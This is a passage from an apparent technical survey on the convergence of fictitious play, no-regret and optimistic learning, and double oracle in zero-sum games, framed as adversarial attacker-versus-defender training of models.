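This rate is $t^{-1/4}$ for the three-patch game and $t^{-1/18}$ for a game with ten strategies on each side. Later work extended the convergence result, but not the rate, to two cases that matter for neural networks: games with a continuum of strategies and players whose best responses are slightly inaccurate.

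However, the theorem's guarantee does not cover a kind of attack that the attacker's training method cannot find. The loop is then fictitious play in the smaller game without that attack, as in the first case of the proof.

Even when exploitability falls to zero, the averages may not settle on one mixture. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives conditions under which they never do. Suppose the defender has two patches, each of which stops one of two exploits, and the attacker also has a third attack that either patch stops a quarter of the time. The value of the game is a 1/4 chance of stopping the attack, and the defender achieves it with any mixture that puts between 1/4 and 3/4 on the first patch. While the defender's average is in that range, the attacker's best response is the third attack, which gives neither patch an advantage. The defender therefore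 keeps choosing whichever patch did better against the earlier attacks until its average leaves the range. The attacker then switches to the exploit that the less-used patch stops, which pushes the average back. No tie-breaking rule stops this drift. Because the mixture never stops changing in such a game, a developer should measure exploitability instead.

### When the two sides share some interests

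Robinson's proof requires the game to be zero-sum. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) showed that fictitious play can fail to converge without this condition. In his example, rewritten here in terms of patches and exploits, each cell gives the defender's payoff first and then the attacker's.

| | Exploit 1 | Exploit 2 | Exploit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
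| Patch 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Patch 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The defender still scores by matching the exploit, but the attacker now scores with only one exploit against each patch. Neither side scores in the other three cells, so both benefit from avoiding them. In the only equilibrium, both sides use each option a third of the time.

Starting from patch 1 and exploit 1, the attacker eventually switches to exploit 3, the only one that beats patch 1. The defender follows with patch 3, the attacker moves to exploit 2, the defender to patch 2, and the attacker back to exploit 1. When the defender returns to patch 1, the cycle begins again. This resembles rock-paper-scissors, but the run lengths grow much faster. Each run is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so a full cycle of six runs is about ten times as long as the last. Each run therefore makes up about 32% of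 the history when it ends, and the averages circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

Shapley showed that the failure depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, and that it still occurs under any tie-breaking rule and when players move alternately. He suggested that fictitious play fails only in games that combine coordination and competition. The abstract of *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* reports more broadly that, in general, fictitious play in non-zero-sum games cannot converge cyclically to an equilibrium in which both players mix more than two strategies.

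Convergence is also guaranteed in some games that are not zero-sum. Moon's survey lists potential games, games in which all players have the same payoffs, and games in which one player has only two strategies and the payoffs satisfy a condition that rules out certain ties. *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games* (Berger, 2003) gives a geometric proof of the continuous-time version of the last result.

Even when each player has only two strategies, convergence can depend on how ties are broken. Moon recounts that Miyasawa proved convergence under one tie-breaking rule in 1961, and that Monderer and Sela found a failure under another in 1996. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* describes coordination games where the players never learn to coordinate. In those games, rules that gradually forget old play and add a little randomness work better than remembering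 everything.

Robinson's theorem covers a verifier's game against a sneaky prover, but not the game in which the prover also has a helpful role, though nobody has shown that this second game cycles the way Shapley's does.

### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's rate is very slow for large games, but it is only an upper limit on the error. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game, as it is in rock-paper-scissors. The conjecture, which stood for 55 years, was plausible because no-regret methods, a family of learning rules with smoother updates, achieve the same rate, and simulations of fictitious play usually showed it too.

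*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved the version of the conjecture in which ties can be broken arbitrarily at every step. Its counterexample is the identity game, which with three strategies is the three-patch game. The paper proved that with $n$ strategies the rate can be as slow as $t^{-1/n}$ if ties are broken to slow convergence.

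For three strategies, their construction starts when the defender has used all the patches equally often and the attacker has used exploit 3 most. The defender keeps choosing patch 3 while the attacker uses exploits 1 and 2, until all three exploits have been used equally often. Patches 1 and 2 are now equally far behind patch 3, so the attacker continues with exploits 1 and 2, and the defender responds with patches 1 and 2. The players are in effect playing a game with two strategies until patches 1 and 2 catch up with patch 3, and then the process repeats.

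Restarting the smaller game slows convergence. In a two-strategy game, the accumulated gap can grow like $\sqrt{t}$, which rises fastest at the beginning. Each restart returns the players to this early period of fast growth, so the accumulated gap in the three-strategy game grows like $t^{2/3}$. Dividing by $t$ gives an exploitability of order $t^{-1/3}$. The four-strategy construction restarts the three-strategy one in the same way, and so on.

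Such careful tie-breaking is unlikely to happen by chance in practice. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved that the counterexample requires it. If each player breaks ties in a fixed order, the rate is $t^{-1/2}$ for every game whose matrix has positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, including the identity game.

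They divide play into phases in which the patch matches the exploit and phases in which it doesn't. In the table of nine steps, the patch matches at step 4, fails to match at steps 5 to 8, and matches again at step 9. Over each pair of phases, the accumulated gap rises by at most a constant, and the pair lasts at least as many steps as the size of the gap at its start. After $s$ pairs, the gap is therefore at most of order $s$. If it grows at that pace, the elapsed time is of order $s^2$, so the gap grows as the square root of time. They also proved that play in the identity game converges no faster than this, apart from a factor that depends on the number of strategies.

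That left open the possibility that Karlin was right whenever ties follow a fixed rule. Wang ruled it out with a ten-action game that has no ties after the first step and in which play converges at $t^{-1/3}$. One action serves only to set the starting scores in the first step. The other nine form three blocks, each a copy of rock-paper-scissors.

The players cycle through rock, paper and scissors within one block, and this cycle sits inside a larger one in which they move from the first block to the second, then the third, and back to the first. Wang chose the payoffs between blocks so that time spent in the other two blocks undoes the progress made in the first. When play returns to the first block, the accumulated gap again grows as if the players had only recently started. Daskalakis and Pan used the same kind of restart, but Wang's payoffs produce it without relying on ties.

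The $k$th visit to a block lasts a number of steps proportional to $k^2$ and raises the accumulated gap by an amount proportional to $k$. After $k$ visits, the total time $t$ is of order $k^3$ and the accumulated gap is of order $k^2$, so the gap divided by the time is of order $1/k$, or $t^{-1/3}$. Wang's formulas give an exploitability of about 0.0011 after 38 million steps, roughly five times that of ordinary rock-paper-scissors after the same number of steps.

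In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed that no single negative power of $t$ bounds the exploitability of fictitious play in all zero-sum games. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player (20 for $k=4$, 31 for $k=5$) in which exploitability falls at a rate of exactly $t^{-1/k}$. Every best response after the first step is unique, so the rate again doesn't depend on how ties are broken.

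Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono build these games recursively, starting from rock-paper-scissors. To slow a game down further, they embed it unchanged in a larger game and add two kinds of action. The first is a single action that becomes the best response exactly when a long stretch of play in the old game ends. Play then moves through a series of reset actions, which restore the relative scores needed for another long stretch in the old game. The resets don't undo the growth in the accumulated gap. The researchers developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

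The slowest of these games don't show what happens in a realistic number of steps. In the 20-action game, the first full pass through the outer loop takes about $10^{67}$ steps. If the payoffs are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the long-run exploitability is about $1.7 \times 10^{-56}\, t^{-1/4}$, far too small to matter. The extreme numbers come from cautious parameter choices, and smaller ones may work. Wang's game is a better warning because its slowdown is visible after millions of steps.

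Researchers do not know which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate. So far they have proved the rate for diagonal games and for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors, under certain conditions on ties and starting points. Nobody has studied whether real attack-and-defence problems have payoff matrices like those of these games or of Wang's.

### What the rates mean in training runs

If exploitability falls as $t^{-1/k}$, cutting it tenfold takes $10^k$ times as many steps.

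| Exploitability falls as | Increase in steps for a tenfold cut | Increase in steps for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-1}$ | 10 | 100 |
| $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

When the payoff matrix is already stored in memory, each step takes a few additions and a comparison, so a computer can run a million steps quickly. In adversarial training, each step requires a full training run for the attacker and another for the defender. The Go experiment by Tseng and colleagues had nine rounds. Even at Karlin's rate, a tenfold improvement on the result of nine rounds would take 900 rounds. The dispute over exponents therefore matters less to developers than it may seem, because even the fastest rate in the dispute requires too many training runs to be practical.

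A good strategy may also take a very long time to appear. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) cites a 2010 result by Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein that in some games the players need exponentially many steps before they first choose any action that belongs to an equilibrium. A defender that resists every known exploit could exist but not enter the population before the training budget runs out, because other versions score slightly better against the attackers so far.

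These rates describe the worst case or particular small games, and training runs differ in ways that could help convergence. A new defender that generalises from past training may stop many attacks at once. Developers can also use only part of the scheme. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier, for example, learns from the solutions of all earlier provers, while each prover faces only the current verifier. Robinson's theorem does not apply to this mixture.

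### Faster variants

Several variants aim for a rate of $1/t$. This seemed possible because a continuous-time version of fictitious play, in which the players adjust continuously, achieves that rate.

In optimistic fictitious play, each player still responds to the opponent's whole history but counts the latest choice twice, as a guess at the next one. In rock-paper-scissors, with the same tie-breaking as before, the players choose rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors and rock. After these six steps they have used each option twice, so exploitability is zero. They then repeat paper, scissors, rock, and exploitability returns to zero every three steps. With ordinary fictitious play, it is still 0.22 after 36 steps.

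Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, explain the difference through the accumulated gap. The gap can never shrink under ordinary fictitious play, but under the optimistic version it cannot grow in any step where the guess leads to the same best responses as the true history would. They prove that it stays below a constant, which makes exploitability fall as $1/t$. However, the proof covers only games with two strategies per player and a unique equilibrium that uses both. In their experiments, the gap also stayed bounded over 10,000 steps in a 15-strategy identity game and a 15-strategy version of rock-paper-scissors. The change would take developers almost no extra work, since it only doubles the weight of the latest saved opponent, but no one has yet proved that it helps in a large game.

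Taking turns does not bring the same improvement as optimism. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that in matching pennies, a game with two strategies per player, alternating play's accumulated gap still grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{t}$ from nearly every starting point, although Robinson had remarked that alternating play seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

In anticipatory fictitious play, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2023, each player calculates, rather than guesses, what the opponent would choose next under ordinary fictitious play. The player then adds that choice to the history and responds to the updated history. In adversarial training, this requires an extra training run for each side at every step to produce the opponent that the other side anticipates.

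Markakis and Santorinaios change how far the averages move at each step. Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest choice a weight of $1/(t+1)$, regardless of the effect on exploitability. Their almost greedy version picks the weight that minimizes exploitability, subject to a small minimum weight. Without that minimum, the method can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, its first move leads to one third rock and two thirds paper, where paper and scissors tie as best responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper, any further move toward paper raises exploitability, so the best weight is zero and the averages never change again unless the minimum forces a small step, which breaks the tie.

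They proved a rate of $1/t$ for zero-sum games of any size, with a constant that depends on the game and can be large. In random games, exploitability fell roughly as the number of strategies divided by $t$. The method assumes that the players can compute the exploitability of every mixture they consider, which is easy when the payoff matrix is known. With neural networks, testing a single candidate weight would require training a fresh attacker and a fresh defender against the resulting mixtures, so the search for a better step could use more training runs than it saves.

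## Does the current model converge, or only the average of past models?

Robinson's theorem covers a defender drawn at random from the whole history, but most developers deploy the last checkpoint, the model at the end of training. Game theorists call a player's current strategy the last iterate and the average of all its strategies so far the average iterate. In the rock-paper-scissors example, only the average iterate converged.

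Fictitious play also makes each side jump to a full best response. Neural networks usually learn instead by gradient steps, which are small changes to the weights in the direction that improves the score fastest. Balcan and colleagues' classifier did better when it took fewer gradient steps per round. But the circling continues no matter how small the steps are, even in a game where each side controls only one number.

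### Gradient steps in a two-number game

Suppose there are two patches and two exploits, and the defender scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The attacker uses exploit 1 with probability $1/2 + x$, and the defender uses patch 1 with probability $1/2 + y$. The defender's expected score is

$$\left(\tfrac12 + x\right)\left(\tfrac12 + y\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - x\right)\left(\tfrac12 - y\right) = \tfrac12 + 2xy .$$

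If we drop the constants and the limits on the probabilities, the game becomes $f(x,y) = xy$, where the attacker chooses $x$ to minimise $f$ and the defender chooses $y$ to maximise it. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where both sides choose at random with equal odds.

If both sides take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same time, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h y_t , \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h x_t .$$

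Squaring and adding these gives $x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+h^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$, because the cross terms cancel. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With $h = 0.1$, the distance grows by half a per cent per step and reaches 1.64 times its starting value after 100 steps. A smaller step size slows the drift without reversing it. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves the same divergence when $x$ and $y$ are vectors.

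With infinitely small steps, the pair would move around a circle, but a step of finite size follows the tangent and so always ends slightly outside the circle.

Attack-and-defence training usually alternates, so the defender responds to the attacker's new position: $y_{t+1} = y_t + h x_{t+1}$. Substituting the updates shows that the quantity

$$x^2 + y^2 - hxy$$

never changes. For $h$ below 2 the pair stays on an ellipse and goes round it for ever. Starting from $(1, 0)$ with $h = 0.1$, it completes a lap about every 63 steps, and its distance from equilibrium stays between 0.98 and 1.03. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved the corresponding result for any payoff matrix when the strategies have no bounds and the steps are small enough. The players stay within a bounded region but never approach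 equilibrium, and from almost every starting point they return arbitrarily close to it again and again.

Two small changes make the path spiral inwards. In the extragradient method, each side makes a trial step, measures the gradient at the trial position, then goes back and uses that gradient for the real step. In the xy game this multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1 - h^2 + h^4}$, which is below 1 whenever $h$ is. The optimistic gradient method avoids the extra measurement by using the previous gradient to guess the next one:

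$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2h y_t + h y_{t-1} , \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 2h x_t - h x_{t-1} .$$

Optimistic fictitious play uses the same idea by counting the opponent's latest choice twice. Bailey and colleagues describe the corrected step as more like a chord of the circle than a tangent, so it ends inside the circle.

| Method, with $h = 0.1$ | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
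|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 |
| Alternating steps | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.61 |

### Why low regret makes the average converge

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned in total by using the best single strategy at every step against the opponent's actual choices. A no-regret method makes regret grow more slowly than the number of steps, whatever the opponent does, so the regret per step approaches zero.

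Fictitious play does not have this property. Its choices are predictable, so an attacker that knew the rule could beat a two-patch defender at every step, although one of the two patches would have stopped at least half of the attacks. Follow-the-regularised-leader methods solve the problem by adding a penalty that keeps the player from moving all its probability at once. The best-known example is multiplicative weights, in which the defender updates its mixture by

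$$p_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{p_i\, e^{\eta (Aq)_i}}{\sum_k p_k\, e^{\eta (Aq)_k}} .$$

In the three-patch game, suppose the defender starts with equal probabilities, the attacker uses the exploits with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\eta = 1$. The defender's next mixture is about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, whereas a best response would put all the probability on patch 1.

The link between regret and equilibrium takes only a few lines. After $T$ steps, the regrets of the defender and the attacker are

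$$R_D = \max_i \sum_t (A q_t)_i - \sum_t p_t^\top A q_t , \qquad R_A = \sum_t p_t^\top A q_t - \min_j \sum_t (A^\top p_t)_j .$$

Adding them cancels the scores that the players actually earned. Since payoffs are linear in each mixture, $\sum_t A q_t$ equals $T A \bar q$, where $\bar q$ is the attacker's average mixture, and the same holds for the defender's average $\bar p$. This leaves

$$\frac{R_D + R_A}{T} = \max_i (A \bar q)_i - \min_j (A^\top \bar p)_j = \mathrm{Gap}(\bar p, \bar q) .$$

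The exploitability of the averages equals the two players' total regret divided by the number of steps, $T$. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) traces this connection to Freund and Schapire's work in 1999. With suitable step sizes, multiplicative weights has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the exploitability of its averages falls as $T^{-1/2}$. For the optimistic version, it falls as $1/T$.

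In the xy game with alternating steps, each change in $y$ equals $h$ times the new $x$, so the attacker's positions over $T$ steps add up to $(y_T - y_0)/h$. The positions stay on the ellipse, which bounds this sum, so the average converges to equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$. With $h = 0.1$, the average position after 1,000 steps is within about 0.02 of equilibrium, while the current position is still about 1 away. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves the same rate for games that have an equilibrium using every strategy.

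The derivation does not bound the exploitability of the final pair, $p_T$ and $q_T$. A developer who reports low regret therefore has evidence only about the average defender, not about the defender they ship.

### How the current mixture behaves

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies follow-the-regularised-leader methods in continuous time, which removes the errors caused by finite steps. It proves that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, then from almost every starting point the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The result holds even if the players use different penalties.

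Their proof tracks the difference between each strategy's total payoff and that of one benchmark strategy. Each strategy's payoff depends on the opponent's mixture and not on the player's own, so a region of starting points keeps its volume as it moves. The region can stretch or bend but can't shrink to a point, so no equilibrium can draw in everything around it. A second quantity, analogous to $x^2 + y^2$ in the xy game, stays constant and keeps these differences from growing without limit. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that any motion with these two properties keeps returning close to where it started. The regret per step in this setting falls as $1/t$, so even very low regret is compatible with endless cycling.

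When no equilibrium uses every strategy, play instead approaches the strategies that appear in some equilibrium and generally circles among them. In the three-patch game, both sides circle forever. But if the defender also has a fourth version that stops all three exploits, that version is its only optimal strategy, and the defender converges to it. Whether the last checkpoint settles can therefore depend on whether a single defender does as well as the best mixture, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

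Finite steps make the current model's behavior worse. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) showed that when an equilibrium uses every strategy, multiplicative weights moves away from it and towards the boundary, where some strategies have almost no probability. Decreasing the step sizes or giving the players different step sizes or penalties does not prevent this. In the two-patch game, a defender near the boundary uses the same patch almost every time, so exploitability is at least about 1/2 even if the current attacker plays badly.

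*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) finds that in almost all zero-sum games, multiplicative weights does not stay within a reasonable range of equilibrium, although the theorem doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors. Bailey and colleagues cite a proof by Cheung and Piliouras that the motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Two runs that start almost identically could therefore end at very different checkpoints, even if their averages match.

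### Optimism, and the cost of a long memory

Optimism makes the last iterate converge in many games besides the xy game. Orabona (2026) points out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* that Popov proved last-iterate convergence for the optimistic gradient method in 1980. The result was so little known that later researchers published weaker ones. Popov's theorem covers any smooth convex-concave game, meaning one where the objective is convex (bowl-shaped) in the minimising side's choices and concave (dome-shaped) in the maximising side's. This includes every matrix game, because the payoffs are linear in each side's mixture.

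The step size must be below $1/(3L)$, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradients change. Popov compared the squared distance to an equilibrium before and after each step. Apart from a small term that carries over from one step to the next, this distance falls by an amount that depends on how far the players moved. Because the distance cannot fall below zero, the movements must shrink to zero. A point where the method stops moving is an equilibrium, and the same inequality prevents players who get close to it from moving away again.

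In zero-sum matrix games, the exploitability of the optimistic gradient method's last iterate falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/2}$. If the constants may depend on the game, the error can shrink by a fixed factor at every step. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proves this for games of the form $x^\top C y$ with an invertible matrix $C$. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) shows that convergence is equally fast in harmonic games, which make up the purely cyclic part of one standard decomposition of games. The best possible rate for matrix games is still unknown, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

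Optimism works better with some methods than with others. Cai, Kroer and colleagues found a small game in which optimistic multiplicative weights takes a very long time to converge (*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, 2024). Each cell below gives the defender's score, with their parameter $\delta$ set to 0.01.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
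| Defence 1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Defence 2 | 0.50 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the attacker uses attack 1 about 99% of the time and the defender splits almost equally between its two defences. Both sides start at equal odds, where defence 2 is much better on average, so the defender moves towards it and the attacker turns to attack 1. Once the attacker uses attack 1 more than 99% of the time, defence 1 becomes the better reply, but by at most 0.01 per step, so the defender drifts back slowly. Attack 1 outscores attack 2 during most of this drift and builds up a large lead in total score.

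When the defender passes the equilibrium, attack 2 becomes the better attack, but attack 1 still leads in the attacker's totals. Erasing that lead takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\delta$. Meanwhile, the defender keeps moving towards defence 1, which attack 2 always beats. Suppose training stops when the defender uses defence 1 with probability 0.7. The defender scores about 0.507 against the current attacker, slightly above the value of the game, but would score only 0.3 against attack 2, and the developer could not see this weakness in the training log.

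Cai and colleagues could make the delay arbitrarily long by making $\delta$ smaller, so no guaranteed rate for the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can depend only on the number of strategies and steps. They proved the same for a broad family of methods that choose each mixture from the total of all past payoffs. The optimistic gradient method avoids this delay because it discards further evidence for attack 1 once that attack's probability reaches its limit of 1. It can then start shifting probability to attack 2 as soon as attack 2 does better.

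Programs that solve poker show a similar pattern. Regret matching, which keeps its full regret totals, performs much worse than regret matching plus, a variant that corresponds to gradient descent and adapts faster. The variant discards out-of-date totals, which is different from a neural network losing an old patch.

Orabona proved in June 2026 that optimistic multiplicative weights does eventually converge for all smooth convex-concave games on mixtures, again with a step size below $1/(3L)$. Earlier proofs had needed extra conditions, such as a unique equilibrium or a start close to one. ChatGPT helped with the main new step, which shows that the players can't slow down near the boundary without reaching an equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it is consistent with the arbitrarily long delays.

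### Picking a checkpoint, or playing the average

A training run may contain a good checkpoint even if the last one is poor. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) shows that in games with two strategies per player, the best pair that optimistic multiplicative weights has reached by step $T$ has exploitability of at most order $T^{-1/6}$. The expected exploitability of a pair drawn at random from the run has no bound of order $T^{-c}$ for any $c > 0$. Picking a checkpoint at random is therefore unreliable, because bad checkpoints can greatly outnumber good ones.

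To find a good checkpoint, a developer would have to train a fresh attacker against each of many candidates. The checkpoint with the lowest measured exploitability may only look strong because its attacker happened to train badly, so the developer would need to test it again with another fresh attacker.

In matrix games, players can make their current strategies converge by playing the average itself. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes a general conversion in which each player runs an ordinary learning method internally but always plays the running average of its outputs. The internal method needs the payoffs against the opponent's internal strategy, which the opponent never plays. Because payoffs are linear, the player can recover them in round $t$ by subtracting $t-1$ times the payoffs against the previous average from $t$ times the payoffs against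 the current average. The last iterate played then converges at the same rate as the average of the internal strategies. The conversion fails if payoffs are not linear in whatever the players average, as with the weights of a neural network.

All these results assume that each side sees how every one of its strategies would have scored. An attacker with only query access to a verifier learns only the outcome of the attack it tried. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that when each side learns only from its own results in this way, no method can guarantee last-iterate convergence faster than $T^{-1/4}$, although averages can reach $T^{-1/2}$. Near equilibrium, a player's options all score almost the same against the opponent's mixture, so each trial gives little information. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* recovers the $T^{-1/2}$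 rate for players who also see what the opponent did. Developers who log every attack during training therefore have an advantage over those who record only wins and losses.

### A moving reference policy

Another remedy changes the game so that the current strategy has somewhere to settle. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, penalise each player for departing from a fixed reference strategy $\mu$. In a matrix game where a player with mixture $\pi$ chooses action $a$ and the opponent with mixture $\pi'$ chooses $a'$, the player's reward becomes

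$$r(a,a') - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi'(a')}{\mu'(a')} .$$

The first penalty discourages the player from using an action more often than the reference does. The last term rewards the player by the amount of the opponent's penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum. Developers of language models often use a similar penalty to keep a model close to its starting point. In continuous time, players using the entropy-based version of the learning method approach the equilibrium of the changed game exponentially fast. That equilibrium differs from the original game's, and a stronger penalty moves it further away.

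Perolat and colleagues correct the shift by solving the changed game, making its solution the new reference, and repeating. A version of this for the xy game uses a squared-distance penalty of strength $\eta$. If the reference is at distance $d$ from the true equilibrium, the changed game's equilibrium is at distance $d\eta/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ from it. With $\eta = 0.5$ and a first reference at distance 1, successive solutions lie at distances 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09.

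With a weaker penalty, the model makes more progress with each change of reference but takes longer to converge between changes. If the penalty is too weak, it cannot overcome the outward drift caused by finite steps. In the xy game with simultaneous steps of size 0.1, this happens when $\eta$ falls below about 0.05.

In poker experiments with neural networks, Perolat and colleagues also found that training could diverge when the penalty was low. On Leduc poker, a small game with 936 distinct situations, they reduced $\eta$ gradually from 1 to 0.05 and reached an exploitability of 0.10. Neural fictitious self-play, which approximates fictitious play with networks, had reached 0.12, and the other algorithms they compared did no better than 0.2. When they moved the reference every 75,000 steps, training converged even with much stronger penalties, so $\eta$ needs less careful tuning. Their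 proof that the references reach a true equilibrium requires every equilibrium to use all strategies, but they conjecture that the result holds more widely.

### What changes with neural networks

A neural network's score is neither convex nor concave in its weights, so none of these convergence theorems applies directly. Averaging the weights of two working models can also produce one that doesn't work. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights computes the same function whether both weights are 1 or both are −1, but averaging the two versions sets both weights to 0, so the output is always zero. Perolat and colleagues cite this difficulty with averaging as a reason to want the current policy itself to converge.

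A developer can still draw a saved network at random. The regret identity holds for this mixture because the expected score of a random draw is the average of the individual scores. But regret is now measured against the best network the architecture could represent. Gradient training finds local improvements and doesn't guarantee low regret, so the average loses its guarantee too.

The current network may also settle into a loop that has nothing to do with a solution. Suppose the defender's objective in the xy game gains a small extra term:

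$$f(x,y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\frac{y^2}{2} - \frac{y^4}{4}\right).$$

Both gradients are zero only at $x = y = 0$. Near that point the extra term pushes the pair outwards, and far away it pulls the pair inwards. For small $\varepsilon$, the pair ends up circling the origin at a distance of about 1.15, from almost any starting point. Small optimistic steps don't stop the circling, because their inward correction is proportional to $h^2$ while the outward push is proportional to $h$.

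Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher proved in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (2020) that a wide class of current algorithms can converge to false attractors, which contain no point where both gradients vanish. Their examples are two-dimensional and almost identical to games like xy. Looping in a false attractor is a worse sign than cycling around an equilibrium, because the average of the positions may not be a good strategy either.

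Training can converge even in some games that are not convex-concave. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves that an extragradient version of mirror descent converges whenever the game satisfies a condition called coherence. Mirror descent is a family of methods that includes gradient descent and multiplicative weights. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary mirror descent spirals outwards while the extragradient version converges. Nobody has shown that a game between a verifier and a prover satisfies the coherence condition.

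A developer might settle for a local solution, where neither side can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by making a small change. When a single model minimises a smooth loss, gradient descent finds such a point in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, because each step lowers the loss and the loss cannot fall for ever. With two opposed sides, there is in general no equivalent quantity that falls with every step.

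*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) proves that finding a local solution is PPAD-complete when one side's options may depend on the other's choice. A PPAD-complete problem always has a solution, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding it. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni's *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* extended the hardness result to the more natural case in which each side chooses freely from its own set.

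Three months later, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) removed the assumption about PPAD. It showed that any algorithm that learns about the game only by measuring scores and gradients needs, in the worst case, a number of measurements exponential in the number of parameters or in $1/\varepsilon$, however much it computes between measurements. The proofs use specially constructed objectives, which *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) describes as very complicated, so they don't show that a typical verifier is this hard to train. They do rule out a general gradient method that reliably brings any attacker and defender to even a local solution.

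The problem is easier if only one side is hard to optimise. Bernasconi and colleagues note that when the objective is concave for the maximising side, algorithms can find local solutions with a number of measurements that grows only polynomially. A developer can arrange this by fixing a list of saved attacks and letting the attacker choose only the probability of using each one. The attacker's objective is then linear in those probabilities, and therefore concave, however complicated the defender's network is. The resulting defence protects only against the attacks on the list.

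## What does solving a game over saved attackers and defenders guarantee?

Double oracle also starts from a list of saved attacks, but adds to it. It finds the best mixtures over the saved attackers and defenders, then searches all possible strategies for better replies to those mixtures and saves any it finds. McMahan, Gordon and Blum designed it for a robot that has to cross a building where an opponent has hidden sensors to detect it (*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, 2003).

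The guarantees below assume exact best responses, which a training run only approximates.

### Double oracle on the three-patch game

Each side starts with a population of one strategy. An iteration has three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, in which both sides may use only their saved strategies. This gives a mixture $p$ for the defender and $q$ for the attacker.
2. Search all strategies, saved or not, for the defender's best response to $q$ and the attacker's best response to $p$.
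3. Add the new responses to the populations and repeat, or stop if neither side can improve.

The second step also measures progress. The defender's best score against $q$ is an upper limit on the value of the game, $V$, and $p$'s worst score against any attacker is a lower limit. The difference between them is the exploitability of $p$ and $q$, so a developer who can compute exact best responses knows how far the current mixtures are from equilibrium.

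The table shows the algorithm on the three-patch game, with ties going to the lowest number.

| Iteration | Saved patches | Saved exploits | Restricted equilibrium | Added | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Patch 1, exploit 1 | Exploit 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | Patch 1, exploit 2 | Patch 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Half each, half each | Exploit 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Half each, exploit 3 | Patch 3 | 1 |
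| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | A third each, a third each | Nothing | 0 |

Double oracle reaches the exact equilibrium of this game at its fifth iteration, whereas fictitious play still has an exploitability of 0.44 after nine steps. However, double oracle has to save every strategy to reach the equilibrium, and its exploitability doubles between iterations 3 and 4.

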